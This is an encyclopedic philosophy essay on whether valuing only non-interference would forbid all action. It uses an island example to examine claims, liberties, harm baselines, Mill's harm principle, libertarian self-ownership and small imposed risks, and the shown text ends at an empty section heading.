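# Whether Anyone Can Act Without Interfering with Others

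## The value of non-interference and the argument that it forbids all action

Non-interference, in ethics and political philosophy, means not intruding on, harming or obstructing other people. Nearly every moral view gives it some weight, and theories of individual rights give it a great deal. Some writers have held that it is all people owe each other until they make contracts. Henry Sidgwick stated that view to test it in *The Methods of Ethics*, his Victorian survey of the main ways of reasoning about morality. He admitted that the abstract formula "commends itself much to my mind", but he ran into difficulty when he tried to apply it to actual people living near each other.

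Part of the appeal of non-interference is that it seems to take no effort or money, whereas helping people takes both. Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that hurtful conduct deserves punishment, but that a mere lack of kindness exposes nobody to it. He wrote that one can often "fulfil all the rules of justice by sitting still and doing nothing", a line that the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Adam Smith* (2022) highlights.

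According to one argument, if sitting still is a way to leave others alone, perhaps it is the only way, and anyone who acts has already interfered. This poses the greatest problem for someone who values only non-interference and has no other aim for themselves or anyone else. That outlook is called mere coexistence here.

Suppose Ada and Ben share an island with one spring and one wood. Ada values mere coexistence. She wants to live beside Ben and leave him alone, not to improve his life, get rich, or make the island a better place. One evening she gets cold, so she cuts some branches and lights a fire. The smoke reaches Ben, and the wood she burns is gone. Whether she has left him alone depends on what interfering is, and a few terms from the theory of rights are useful for answering that.

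### Claims, liberties and constraints

A claim is a right that places a duty on someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights gives the example of an employee, who has a claim to wages because the employer owes the employee a duty to pay them. A liberty is a permission. A person is at liberty to do something when no one has a claim that they not do it. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) gives the example of pinching one's own nose, since no one owes anyone a duty not to do so.

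Both definitions go back to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. C(X,Y)p means "X has a claim against Y that p", and D(Y,X)p means "Y has a duty to X, which Y discharges if and only if p". The two are equivalent. X has a permission as regards Y to make p true when it is not the case that D(X,Y)not-p. Hohfeld and Thomson call this permission a privilege, and Thomson reserves "liberty" for a permission bundled with claims that others not get in the way. Here "liberty" means only the bare permission. In an example of Hohfeld's, a man tells another to eat his salad if he can, but refuses to promise not to hold on to the dish. The second man does no wrong by eating the salad, even though the first may hold on to the dish without wronging him.

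To infringe a claim is to act against it, whether or not there is a good excuse. Someone who runs across a neighbour's garden without permission to pull a child out of the pond infringes the neighbour's claim, and does so rightly. (Thomson says "violate" for the cases where the infringement is wrong.)

A constraint is a rule against doing something even when doing it would produce a better result. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) borrows a case from Philippa Foot in which a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, and the only road that will get there in time has a walker on it who cannot get out of the way. Most people think the driver must not run the walker over, even though five deaths are worse than one. Robert Nozick contrasted such constraints with goals, and *Nozick on Rights* explains that respecting a right as a constraint does not depend on calculating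 the effects. Mere coexistence is a constraint in this sense. Ada's concern is that she herself should not interfere with Ben. She is not trying to reduce the total interference on the island, so she would not tie up a third islander to stop him from pestering Ben.

The last pair of terms is doing and allowing, which distinguishes bringing about a harm from letting it happen. Someone who pours weedkiller on a friend's houseplant does harm to it, while someone who leaves it to dry out, on the usual view, allows harm. This distinction is close to the difference between moving and keeping still, but not identical to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up, which looks like doing harm by inaction, and a benefactor who lets a child starve by telephoning to cancel a regular payment, which looks like allowing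 harm by action. Philosophers disagree about how to classify both cases.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has two strands, one about the effects of actions and the other about the resources that actions use. Here, affecting a person means making any difference to them, good, bad or neutral, and limiting a person means removing an option they would otherwise have had. Harming differs from both because it requires leaving someone worse off than some stated baseline.

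1. A person who holds mere coexistence must never interfere with anyone.
2. Every action affects other people.
3. To affect a person is to interfere with them.
4. So, from 2 and 3, every action interferes with someone.
5. Every action uses space, matter or energy.
6. Space, matter and energy are finite, so using them limits other people.
7. To limit a person is to interfere with them.
8. So, from 5, 6 and 7, every action interferes with someone.
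9. So, from 1 together with either 4 or 8, mere coexistence forbids every action.

Under this argument, people may act only if they are isolated from everyone else, and almost nobody is. Ada could light her fire if she lived on an island that no one else could reach, so far away that her smoke thinned to nothing before it reached another person, and if no one else could ever have used her wood.

Either strand is enough on its own, so someone who shows that drifting smoke is no interference must still deal with the missing wood. The strands also apply to different cases. Suppose Ada burns a fallen tree in a gully that Ben never visits, on a night when the wind blows out to sea. Ben sees and smells nothing and goes on as before, so it is hard to find a difference she has made to him. But she has removed one of his options, because he could have had that tree.

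Sidgwick came near to saying that every action affects other people when he remarked that hardly any satisfaction of a natural impulse is free of possible annoyance to others, but he allowed for exceptions and claimed only that annoyance was possible. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill has a critic say that "No person is an entirely isolated being", and that even someone who ruins only himself hurts the people close to him and usually reduces the general resources of the community. But the critic is talking about serious or permanent damage, which Ada does not cause by scratching her ear in the dark. Including cases like hers requires an appeal to very remote effects. MacAskill and Mogensen make such an appeal in their own argument, which holds that small disturbances now change who is born later. Without some such addition, the premise that every action affects others is true of most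 of what people do in company and doubtful for the rest.

The claim that every action uses something is stronger. Jeremy Waldron (1991), in *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom*, begins from what he calls truisms: "Everything that is done has to be done somewhere", and many actions also need tools or raw materials. Land is finite, so there are only so many places a person can be. Immanuel Kant made the limited surface of the earth a starting point for a theory of shared law. Waldron used the truisms to show that when other people own all the places, homeless people may not be anywhere and so may not do anything. The truisms also apply to Ada, who has to stand somewhere to light her fire, and while she is there Ben cannot stand in the same place.

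Sidgwick saw the resource problem too. He wrote that a man who takes a particular thing can limit others' freedom even though the rest of the world is still open to them, since they may want that very thing and may find nothing as good without a lot of labour and search. He concluded that freedom from interference could not be the one ultimate principle of justice, not that people should stop acting, because applying the principle meant weighing the evils of restraint against other evils. A person committed to mere coexistence cannot accept this moderate conclusion, because she has given up the other values she would need to weigh.

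### Where one can resist it

The step from affecting others to interfering with them is the easiest to doubt. Mill granted his critic that private conduct affects other people, but held that an act leaves the province of liberty only when it breaches a definite duty or causes definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to someone. He was asking when society may step in, not when Ada may light a fire, but his distinction applies to both questions. Thomson gives a neater example. A man has every right to eat his salad. He has a complaint if someone snatches the plate away, but not if someone sings so beautifully that his attention wanders from his food, though both interfere with his lunch. "There are, after all, interferences and interferences", she writes, and she concedes that it is not easy to say which ones a person has a claim against.

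It is hard to decide which effects on other people should count as interference. Sidgwick noticed that if "freedom" means only freedom of action, people may annoy each other as much as they like short of constraint, which would obviously satisfy no one. If it also includes freedom from pain and annoyance, protecting it fully would restrict everyone to an intolerable degree. For example, if Ben may complain only when Ada physically stops him from doing something, she can smoke him out of his hut every night, but if he may complain of anything unpleasant, she cannot cook fish when he dislikes the smell.

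One of the two weak steps in the resource strand is the move from "finite" to "limits others". If Ada takes a cup of water from a spring that runs all day, she takes nothing Ben will miss. He can no longer drink that particular cupful, but whether he has lost a meaningful option depends on how finely one counts options, and the argument needs them counted very finely. The wood is a better case for the argument, since a burnt log does not come back. Sidgwick allowed that a person's freedom covers the use of a thing while they are actually using it, and objected only to keeping others away from it afterwards. That distinction works for a rock that Ada sits on and then leaves, but not for firewood, because burning it permanently prevents anyone else from using it.

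The argument can also be challenged at the step from limiting others' choices to interfering with them. If Ada and Ben each have only a liberty to gather wood, neither has a claim that the other leave any. Like Hohfeld's two men with the salad, whoever gets to the branch first limits the other's choices without infringing any claim. This reply succeeds only if interfering means infringing a claim, which then requires an explanation of where claims come from. That may be awkward for someone who values only non-interference, since the explanation cannot appeal to fairness or to what would make the island prosper.

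The word "never" in the opening premise is also open to question, since most people who believe in rights allow exceptions to them. Thomson rejects outright the idea that rights are absolute, and examines the suggestion that one may infringe a claim when doing so would produce sufficiently more good. Ada cannot use this suggestion as it stands. She does not recognise goods such as her own warmth, so she could weigh only more non-interference against Ben's smoke. To soften the prohibition, she must argue within her own view that some interferences are too slight to matter or that a smaller one is better than a larger one.

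The list omits the assumption that doing nothing interferes with nobody. People who hear that mere coexistence forbids every action tend to take Smith's remark for granted and make this assumption, picturing Ada lying on the beach, innocent and slowly starving. On the resource strand, the assumption is very doubtful. Waldron adds, only half in jest, that a person has to be somewhere to exist, so someone with no permitted place would not be permitted to exist. Even when she lies still, Ada takes up part of the beach, and if she is lying across the path to the spring, she plainly obstructs Ben.

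### Forbidding everything and guiding nothing

If the premises are true, mere coexistence forbids every action. The further conclusion that the value is empty and gives Ada no guidance about how to live needs more support.

If lying still interferes with no one, Ada knows that she must lie still, even though she may find it unbearable and will certainly die of it. MacAskill and Mogensen draw a similar conclusion, that people should try to do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd and direct it against defenders of constraints on doing harm. A person could nonetheless follow this rule, more or less closely.

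Non-interference fails to guide action only if it favours no option over any other. To reach that conclusion, one must also assume that doing nothing interferes and that interference is all or nothing, so that a wisp of smoke counts the same as burning down Ben's hut. Thomson, discussing how to assess consequences, observes that if an event will happen whatever a person does, its goodness or badness belongs equally to every option and "cancels out". Likewise, if Ada interferes with Ben whether or not she lights the fire, the fact that she interferes doesn't help to compare her options, but how much she interferes still may. Thomson also imagines someone who forgetfully promises the same person both to be in her office at four o'clock and not to be there then. Whatever she does, she infringes a claim, so a rule against ever infringing claims forbids both options, but we can still ask which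 is better.

A value can also fail to guide action even if it forbids almost nothing. On the narrow reading Sidgwick described, only outright constraint counts as interference, so Ada may do nearly anything she likes. Mere coexistence is her only value, and on this reading it gives her no reason to choose one permitted act over another, so she must fall back on habit or appetite.

The two conclusions call for different objections. If Ada can keep a rule only by starving, the rule is too demanding. If she cannot keep it even by starving, "too demanding" is the wrong description. Neera Badhwar makes this point in *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?* about rights over one's own body so strict that a passing sound or a ray of light would infringe them. Calling such rights too demanding, Badhwar argues, suggests that people could respect them if they tried harder or were better creatures, when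 nobody could in a world with other people in it. Which objection applies to Ada's case therefore depends on whether she would still interfere with Ben by lying on the beach.

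## Which effects on others count as interference

Whether Ada interferes with Ben by lying on the beach depends on what counts as interference. The argument against her relies on a broad definition, under which anyone who affects or limits another person interferes with them. But affecting someone is different from limiting them, and both are different from harming or wronging them. Wronging someone means infringing their claim without a good enough justification.

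Suppose Ada and Ben both apply to run a ferry, and Ada gets the job. This affects Ben, who is disappointed, and limits him, because he could otherwise have had the job. He may well be poorer than if she had never applied. But he has no claim against her applying, so she does not wrong him, provided she did not use bribery.

Suppose Ben is a strict vegetarian and Ada eats fish. Her supper affects him, perhaps badly. *The Traditional Interpretation*, by C. L. Ten on the Victorian Web, quotes Mill's critic Robert Paul Wolff, who pointed out that the mere presence of a meat-eater may pain a principled vegetarian as much as a blow to the face. But Ada removes none of Ben's options, unless one counts the option of living on an island where nobody eats fish. Few people would say he is entitled to have her change her diet.

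On another day Ada leaves her cart on the only bridge over the river. This limits what Ben can do even if he sleeps all afternoon and never hears of it, though in that case it hardly affects him. If he was on his way to fetch a doctor, it may harm him seriously. Whether it wrongs him depends on whether he has a claim to cross or only a liberty, like Hohfeld's man with the salad.

That night her lamp throws a little light through Ben's window while he sleeps with his face to the wall. If this counts as affecting him, nearly everything does. The light neither limits nor harms him, but it could still wrong him if his claims over his room are strict enough. The usual example of a harmless wrong is a trespass that leaves no trace. The philosopher David Owens explains why such a trespass is wrong by appealing to a convention of property that serves people's interest in controlling what others may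 do. Healey objects that an interest can explain why an act wrongs someone only if the act will, or at least can, make that person's life go worse.

Most people would call the cart on the bridge interference, but hardly anyone would say the same of the ferry post or the lamp. If affecting or limiting someone were enough, winning the post would be interference too. Harming someone is a closer fit, but a person can also interfere without doing harm. If Ada locks up Ben's tobacco for the sake of his lungs, she interferes with him even though he may be better off for it. Mill wrote *On Liberty* largely against this kind of interference, and held that a man's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him.

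### Counting every effect

Economists commonly define an externality as a benefit or harm to others that a person did not take into account when deciding to act. The standard examples are factory smoke, which harms others, and education, which benefits people other than the pupil.

*The Ethics of Externalities*, a 2011 Mises Daily article from an institute that promotes free markets, uses this definition to argue that every action in a society has externalities. Someone who gets up fifteen minutes later may add to a traffic jam and make strangers late. A good breakfast may improve her mood, which benefits everyone she meets and perhaps the people they meet. To take all these effects into account, she would have to observe a parallel world for each thing she could have done instead, at every waking moment. The article concludes that a duty to count every effect is a poor ethical standard because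 no action could meet it.

The author is arguing against government regulation, but the reasoning is close to the argument against Ada. It succeeds against anyone who thinks that people must account for all their effects on others, but it does not show that these effects are interferences. On this definition, whether an effect is external depends on whether the person took it into account. Someone who cheers up a stranger without noticing has therefore produced an external effect. An arsonist who considers his victim's loss and burns the house down anyway has taken the loss into account, so if we used the definition to pick out interferences, the loss would not count as one.

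Economists don't usually conclude that people should stop an activity just because it has externalities. On the standard view, a factory owner who ignores the harm from the factory's smoke produces too much and should produce less, but not necessarily stop. Ronald Coase added that such harm is reciprocal, since protecting Ben from the smoke of Ada's fire deprives Ada of the fire.

### Mill on direct and indirect effects

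Mill accepted that people's conduct affects others, but he distinguished direct effects from indirect ones. When he wrote of conduct that affects only the person himself, he meant "directly, and in the first instance", because whatever affects a man may affect others through him.

Mill's examples show how he applied his test of definite duties and definite damage. He thought a man who squanders his money and cannot pay his debts deserves blame, and perhaps punishment, for failing his creditors, not for his extravagance. The man would be just as guilty if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. Mill would not punish a man simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. He called the vaguer injuries that private vices supposedly do to society "constructive", and thought society could bear them for the sake of freedom.

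Mill treated offence differently. People who resent a neighbour's religion may feel it as an injury to themselves, but he saw "no parity" between someone's feeling for his own opinion and another person's annoyance that he holds it, just as he saw none between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. The comparison is persuasive partly because the purse already belongs to the owner. Applying it to Ada's fish supper assumes that her diet is hers to decide. Most people would agree that it is, but this is a view about rights, and someone who started only from non-interference could not take it for granted.

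Mill also described what happens when people don't distinguish effects that count as interference from those that don't. The secretary of a temperance society, campaigning for a ban on the sale of alcohol, complained that the drink trade invaded his "social rights" by causing disorder, costing him taxes and surrounding his path with dangers. Mill replied that this amounts to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought. Such a right would leave people no freedom except perhaps to hold opinions in secret, because anyone who voiced a harmful opinion would be invading everybody's social rights. He thought the principle monstrous. The argument that every action interferes is even more restrictive, because a person who keeps an opinion secret still takes up space that others could use.

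Mill discussed contests like the one for the ferry post. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination, he wrote, gains from other people's loss, "from their wasted exertion and their disappointment". He held that the losers have no right to be spared this, and that society should step in only against fraud, treachery or force. His reason was that mankind does better when people pursue their aims without worrying about such losses. Ada cannot use this reason, because she does not value the general good. However badly the island needs a ferry, she may compete for the post only if beating Ben fairly does not interfere with him.

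### Interests, desires and harm

Perhaps interference means damage to someone's interests, which is how J. C. Rees read Mill. On his reading, whether an act affects someone is a question of fact, and almost anything may affect a person who is unusually sensitive. But saying that an act affects someone's interests partly involves judging, by some standard, that the effect is important.

It is difficult to choose a standard for which interests count. Rees held that interests "depend for their existence on social recognition". Richard Wollheim objected that this makes Mill's principle conservative, because people gain freedom only after the norms have changed, and relative, because it permits different things in different societies. If most people on an island recognised an interest in fish-free surroundings, they could forbid Ada's supper. Ted Honderich proposed counting only the interests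 that people ought to have, judged by utility, roughly the greatest balance of happiness. Ten argues in the Victorian Web's chapter that the liberty principle is then no longer distinct from the principle of utility. We would have to know what utility requires before we could say whose interests an act damages.

Ten himself thinks that Mill used "interests" and "effects" interchangeably and cared about how an effect comes about. On this reading, an act affects people indirectly if it affects them only because they dislike it or think it immoral. This settles much of the fish case without ranking interests. Smoke from the pan that stings Ben's eyes affects him directly, but his horror at what Ada is eating is an indirect effect. The smell of frying is hard to classify as either. The test doesn't help with the ferry, because Ben loses the post whatever he thinks of Ada's conduct.

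R. M. Hare had a simpler standard. He held that to harm people is to act against their interests, which means preventing the fulfilment of some desire of theirs. In the Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Ten points out that, by this standard, a Jew quietly going about his daily business harms a fanatical Nazi who wants him dead, merely because the Nazi does not get his wish. Hare trusted that in real life the victims' desires would outweigh the fanatics', but it is still hard to accept that the victim does the Nazi any harm. Similarly, if Ben wanted the island to himself, Ada would harm him just by living there, regardless of any smoke or firewood.

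Ten suggests that Mill connected harm with breaking the rules a society needs to survive, such as those against violence and theft. But although a society needs some set of property rules, many different sets would do, so whether taking a log is theft varies from place to place. On Ten's reading, Mill chooses among these sets by their utility, which Ada cannot do.

Joel Feinberg, writing with criminal law in mind, defined harm as a wrongful setback to interests. Bad luck or an earthquake can defeat a person's interests, he wrote, but only people can "invade" them, and in the usual legal sense only an invasion is a harm. Perry (2003) lists Feinberg's conditions in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*: one person harms another when she acts, intentionally or carelessly and without excuse or justification, in a way that sets back the other's interests and violates their right.

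By this definition, Ada does not harm Ben by winning the ferry post, because he had no right to it. Nor does she harm him by shining her lamp, because that sets back none of his interests. She does harm him with the cart if he needed to cross, had a right to, and she had no excuse. These verdicts are sensible, but reaching them requires knowing what rights Ben has. Perry objects that a person who sets back someone's interests has harmed them even if she was not at fault and violated no right. Fault and rights matter to the further question of whether she is to blame or ought to pay. Here "harming" keeps its plainer sense of making someone worse off than a baseline.

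### Baselines for harm

Writers on harm disagree about what baseline to measure it against. Some compare how a person is after an act with how they would have been without it, and others with how they were before it. One could also compare how they are with how they would have been if the person who acted had done what she owed them.

Perry separates the first two comparisons with *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case. Two fires with separate origins joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Whoever started one of them left the owner worse off than before, but no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Feinberg gives the reverse case, in which a kidnapper keeps a contestant from a beauty pageant where she would have won a million dollars. She is no worse off than the day before, but far worse off than she would have been. He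 also describes a careless doctor who leaves a patient better off than before, but worse off than if she had done her duty.

The comparisons also give different verdicts on Ada's fire:

| What happens | Compared with what would have happened otherwise | Compared with how Ben was before | Compared with how he would be if Ada had done what she owed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her smoke fills Ben's hut | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed only if she owed him clear air |
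| Her smoke fills the hut, but another islander's fire would have done the same | Not harmed | Harmed | Not harmed, even if she owed him clear air |
| She burns a log that Ben would have collected the next day | Harmed | Not harmed | Harmed only if she owed it to him to leave the log |

Perry prefers the comparison with the past, which helps Ada most with her use of resources. If she takes only what nobody is using yet, other people are no worse off than before, so most of her drinking and gathering harms no one. But burning the log counts as harmless only if we ignore Ben's chance of getting it. If having a log within easy reach already made him better off, he is worse off once she burns it.

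The comparison with what would have happened otherwise makes harm depend on events that Ada may know nothing about. Feinberg worried about a careless taxi driver who breaks a passenger's leg, so that the passenger misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone aboard. This comparison implies that the driver greatly benefited the passenger, which conflicts with the common-sense view that he harmed him. Feinberg answered that the driver did harm the passenger during the interval before the crash, because the passenger was worse off during that time. Perry replies that a test based on what would have happened should include all of it, and that even during that interval the passenger was on course to live instead of die.

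Feinberg also imagined a second gang ready to kidnap the contestant if the first had not. She is then no worse off than she was before or would otherwise have been, yet he thought it obvious that her kidnappers harmed her. Similarly, if a third islander was about to burn the log anyway, Ada does no harm on either comparison.

In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott treats harm as being caused to be worse off than under an explicitly specified alternative. On this account, Ada's small fire may harm Ben compared with no fire and benefit him compared with the bonfire she had planned. This is a sensible description of what she does, but a rule against ever harming anyone must also specify which alternative matters, and doing nothing is only one candidate.

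Comparing how Ben fares with how he would have fared if Ada had done what she owed him works for the ferry contest and the careless doctor, but it cannot define non-interference. If all she owes him is not to interfere, then she interferes when she leaves him worse off than he would have been if she had not interfered, which is circular.

### Interference with and without a theory of rights

The libertarian Murray Rothbard's well-known attempt to base a political theory on leaving people alone faces a similar circularity. He began from a non-aggression principle, which forbids anyone to aggress against the person or property of anyone else, and he defined aggression as starting the use or threat of physical violence against them. In *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, Zwolinski (2016) argued that when libertarians understand aggression in moral terms, their principle is really about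 protecting property rights. In *Libertarianism, Oversimplified*, Zwolinski (2024) gives the example of someone who carries a television out of another person's living room. This is aggression if the television belongs to the person who lives there, and restitution if that person stole it from the one carrying it away. An observer can't tell which it is without knowing who owns the television, so a theory of ownership has to come before the non-aggression principle.

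The same problem arises for interference. If it means making a difference to people or reducing their options, then people interfere with each other all the time. Zwolinski imagines someone stuck on a desert island whose only way out is a small boat. Anyone who takes the boat makes him less free, whether or not he owned it. Zwolinski argues that property rights in general limit the people they exclude. If interference instead means violating rights, Ada may light her fire as long as Ben has no right against it. But then her outlook rests on a theory of rights rather than on non-interference.

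Much of the force of the argument against her comes from switching between these two meanings. "Never interfere" is an attractive rule when people think of burglary and assault. But the premises about affecting and limiting are true only if the word also covers the lamp and the ferry post, and few people would want a rule against interfering in that sense.

Defining interference by rights also has a drawback. In *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, a reply to the libertarian Walter Block, Zwolinski (2026) describes a society where a single corporation has legitimately bought entire cities and sets strict rules for their residents. If freedom means only that nobody violates property rights, these residents are free, and so is a justly convicted prisoner in his cell. On the island, suppose Ada had fairly acquired all the land around Ben's hut. She could keep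 him in his doorway for life and, by this definition, truthfully say that she had left him alone. Zwolinski argues that anyone who defines freedom this way can no longer see the conflicts between freedom and property.

In *The NAP is Back!*, Zwolinski writes that libertarians should keep the non-aggression principle but cannot really base their theory on it. That position works for someone who can rely on other values, but mere coexistence excludes such values.

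The best reply on Ada's behalf defines interference without appealing to rights, but more narrowly than "making a difference". Lester takes a step in this direction in *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism*, where he calls for a conception of liberty that does not presuppose property. On one such definition, Ada interferes with Ben when, and only when, she stops or spoils something he is already doing, such as sleeping, cooking, mending his nets or walking to the spring. This definition might even produce rights. If Ben is growing beans on a plot, a rule against spoiling what he is doing protects the plot while he tends it, so something like property follows from non-interference.

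This definition handles these cases well. Ada does not interfere with Ben by winning the ferry post, because he hoped for the job but was not yet doing it. Her lamp does not disturb his sleep, and her fish supper does not stop him from eating his beans. Her cart does interfere if he is on the road to the bridge. Her fire interferes when the smoke drives him away from his nets, but not when it thins out above the trees.

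Whether an effect interferes with someone depends on what that person is doing, which can be hard to decide. If Ben means to cross the bridge on Thursday, it is unclear whether a cart that Ada abandons there on Monday already interferes with him. If he goes to the headland to enjoy having it to himself, Ada spoils that by walking past, though it seems odd to say that she must keep away. Christmas's *The Possibility of Thick Libertarianism* raises a related difficulty about non-aggression. A judge has to settle on an understanding of the case before applying the principle, and cannot use the principle to choose that understanding.

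Ada may need only a little outside help, such as a local custom about who gives way to whom. She has a reason to learn whichever custom Ben already follows, because it will help her stay out of his way, though she has no reason to think it better than any other.

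## Small intrusions and small risks under strict rights

Customs differ from place to place, and some let people treat each other terribly. Ada might prefer a line that no custom can move, and the obvious place to draw it is at Ben's skin. His body is his own, so leaving him alone means at least not touching or damaging it without his permission.

Self-ownership is the view that people have the same rights over their own bodies that owners have over their things. John Locke wrote that "every man has a property in his own person", and Nozick and Rothbard drew on the idea. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, illustrates its appeal with a spare kidney. Ben could manage with one kidney, and a dying patient needs his other one. Most people think a surgeon may not take it from him by force. Self-ownership explains why without measuring how much Ben would miss the kidney,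 because it belongs to him.

Defenders of self-ownership use the right to explain why the state may not stop an adult from smoking cannabis or sleeping with another consenting adult, and why it may not take a rich man's money because a poor man needs it more. If the right weakened whenever overriding it did little harm, someone would have to weigh harms and benefits in each case, and would sometimes decide against freedom. So they hold that the right is very strong, perhaps absolute, and just as strong against a small harm as against a large one. Nozick wrote that, in the natural rights tradition, stealing "a penny or a pin or anything" is a violation.

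Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who defend self-ownership, define full self-ownership as, roughly, the strongest set of rights a person can have over herself while everyone else has the same rights. They admit that, on this definition, a man putting out a dangerous fire violates someone's self-ownership if he accidentally sends a chip of stone flying and it lightly flicks her hand a hundred yards away. They expect most people with libertarian leanings to reject this result, and they allow for exceptions.

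### From factory smoke to lamplight

Rothbard welcomed this strictness when it applied to factories. The libertarianism.org essay *Libertarianism and Pollution* discusses the environment chapter of *For a New Liberty*, his 1973 statement of libertarian principles. In that chapter, Rothbard wrote that a factory owner who sends smoke into other people's lungs commits "aggression pure and simple", just as an arsonist does. He rejected the argument of economists who would let the smoke continue if its benefits exceeded its costs, and compared it to the claim, before the American Civil War, that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive to grow.

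But Rothbard's argument also applies to a commuter's car and a wood fire, since both put unwanted particles into strangers' lungs. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, David Friedman, himself a libertarian, extended the argument to light. A landowner can plainly object if someone fires a thousand-megawatt laser beam across his land. Friedman then considered a beam no brighter than a flashlight. If the owner has an absolute right to control his land, he wrote, "the intensity of the laser beam should not matter." By this standard, Ada wrongs Ben when her lamp shines a little light through his window.

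Rothbard's later, partial answer was that radio waves violate nobody's rights because people can't perceive them and they do no harm, so they don't interfere with an owner's use or enjoyment of his property. As *Libertarianism and Pollution* points out, this doesn't cover smoke, noise or glare, which people can perceive. It also fits badly with Rothbard's view that value is subjective. If an owner dreads radio waves, or wants those frequencies for himself, Rothbard has no basis for telling him that his enjoyment is unaffected. Torpman (2021), in *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, adds that a test of what people can perceive would permit molesting a sleeping person who never finds out, or exposing people to radiation without their knowledge. Rothbard's condition that the waves do no harm rules out the radiation, but it is much less clear that it rules out the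 molestation if harm means only damage that the victim could later discover.

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, used pollution to test natural property rights in general. People usually associate such rights with leaving business alone, but Railton argued that they look very different when applied to pollution. He thought that if we take seriously how a shared environment connects people, it is inapt to picture them as separated by boundaries like those around property.

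Sobel built on Railton's work by imagining a pollutant that comes from driving cars, flying planes, mowing lawns and making toasters. Its only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year, and how badly they itch depends on how much of it has landed on them. Even at its worst, the itch is only annoying.

People own their skin, so they have a right that nobody irritate it without their permission. Cars release pollutants that irritate skin, so anyone who drives infringes the rights of everyone the pollutants land on. If the strength of a right doesn't depend on the size of the harm, justifying a single itch takes as much good as justifying the removal of a kidney. Driving causes a great many itches and does far too little good to justify them by that standard, so it would be impermissible. The same reasoning would rule out most factories and perhaps most fires. Driving would be permissible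 if everyone affected consented, but one person's refusal could stop all traffic.

Nozick disliked this result, which he thought was a poor fit for a free society with "a presumption in favor of liberty". Sobel notes that Nozick must also have been thinking of liberty as having plenty of worthwhile things one may do. If liberty is just the freedom to do whatever violates nobody's rights, the drivers have lost none of it, and neither has Zwolinski's justly convicted prisoner. Libertarians usually expect the two kinds of liberty to go together, but forbidding small intrusions leaves people with fewer worthwhile things they may do, without reducing their liberty in the rights-based sense.

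Sobel, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, traces the trouble to two assumptions. "No Lower Limit" means that any harm from crossing a person's boundary, however slight, infringes a right. "All Infringements are Equal" means that every infringement needs the same amount of good to justify it. Someone who accepts both must protect people as strongly against an unwanted touch on the hand as against a stabbing. That example comes from a reply to Sobel, *Self-Ownership, the Conflation Problem, and Presumptive Libertarianism* (2015), which recommends treating self-ownership as a presumption whose content people work out when they apply it. This avoids the absurdity, but until that content is settled, Ada can't use the presumption to decide whether to light her fire.

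### Risks that probably harm nobody

Unlike the itch pollutant, which is certain to land on people, a plane that flies over Ben's hut will probably make no difference to him apart from the noise, but there is a tiny chance that it will crash into his roof. Driving to work is similar, since most trips injure nobody but each one puts many pedestrians at slight risk. Sobel supposes that the chance of a plane hitting a given person is one in a trillion, and observes that even throwing a stick for a dog might injure someone out of sight.

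Nozick asked how small the chance of a harm must be before a person may impose it. One answer uses expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An act then violates a person's rights when

*p × h > T*

where *p* is the probability, *h* is the size of the harm and *T* is a fixed limit. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a 500-unit injury, for instance, is half a unit of expected harm. If *T* is one unit, Ada may impose that risk on Ben.

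Nozick saw that his tradition could not use this answer. If half a unit is below the limit, Ada may also take a pin from Ben when losing it would certainly harm him by half a unit, which is theft under that tradition. Forbidding even the smallest theft requires setting *T* to zero. Then every risk of harm is a violation, including the risks from the flight and the stick. Nozick noticed that a limit of zero would also rule out criminal justice, since any system of punishment runs some risk of punishing the innocent.

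If a risk infringed a right only when the harm happened, someone who played Russian roulette with a stranger's head and got an empty chamber would have infringed no right. This proposal also doesn't help with the itch, which is certain to happen.

Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka suggest that risks below some level might not count. They also suggest excusing harms that nobody could reasonably foresee, but this wouldn't excuse pilots and drivers, who know about the risks they impose. Sobel has several objections to a cutoff. It would let the state run a lottery for people's organs, as long as each person's chance of losing was small enough. A slight increase in risk would matter enormously if it crossed the cutoff, but not at all if it stayed below. Small risks also add up. If the limit is one in a million, a thousand people who each stay just under it can together give Ben almost a one-in-a-thousand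 chance of injury without any of them infringing his rights. And a carcinogen that gives each person who breathes it in a one-in-a-billion chance of dying is trivial if one person is exposed, but will kill one person on average if a billion are.

A cutoff also ignores why someone is taking the risk. With enough chambers in the revolver, Russian roulette is no more dangerous to the stranger than a passing plane, yet most people would forbid the game and allow the flight. Sobel suspects the difference is how much good each is likely to do. This explanation is plausible, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to decide what people may do to each other without considering social benefits.

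Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, proposes a narrower right against risks that people impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally. This would allow a careful driver to go to work. But deciding how careful a driver must be usually means weighing the danger against the value of travel, so the benefits still have to be considered.

Charles Fried proposed that people might agree to accept trivial risks from others in return for permission to impose their own. According to Sobel, Railton objected that people impose very unequal risks on each other. Someone who never drives or flies would get little out of the bargain. Nozick could not assume that such a person had tacitly accepted it, since he held that tacit consent is worthless.

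### Crossing a boundary and paying for it

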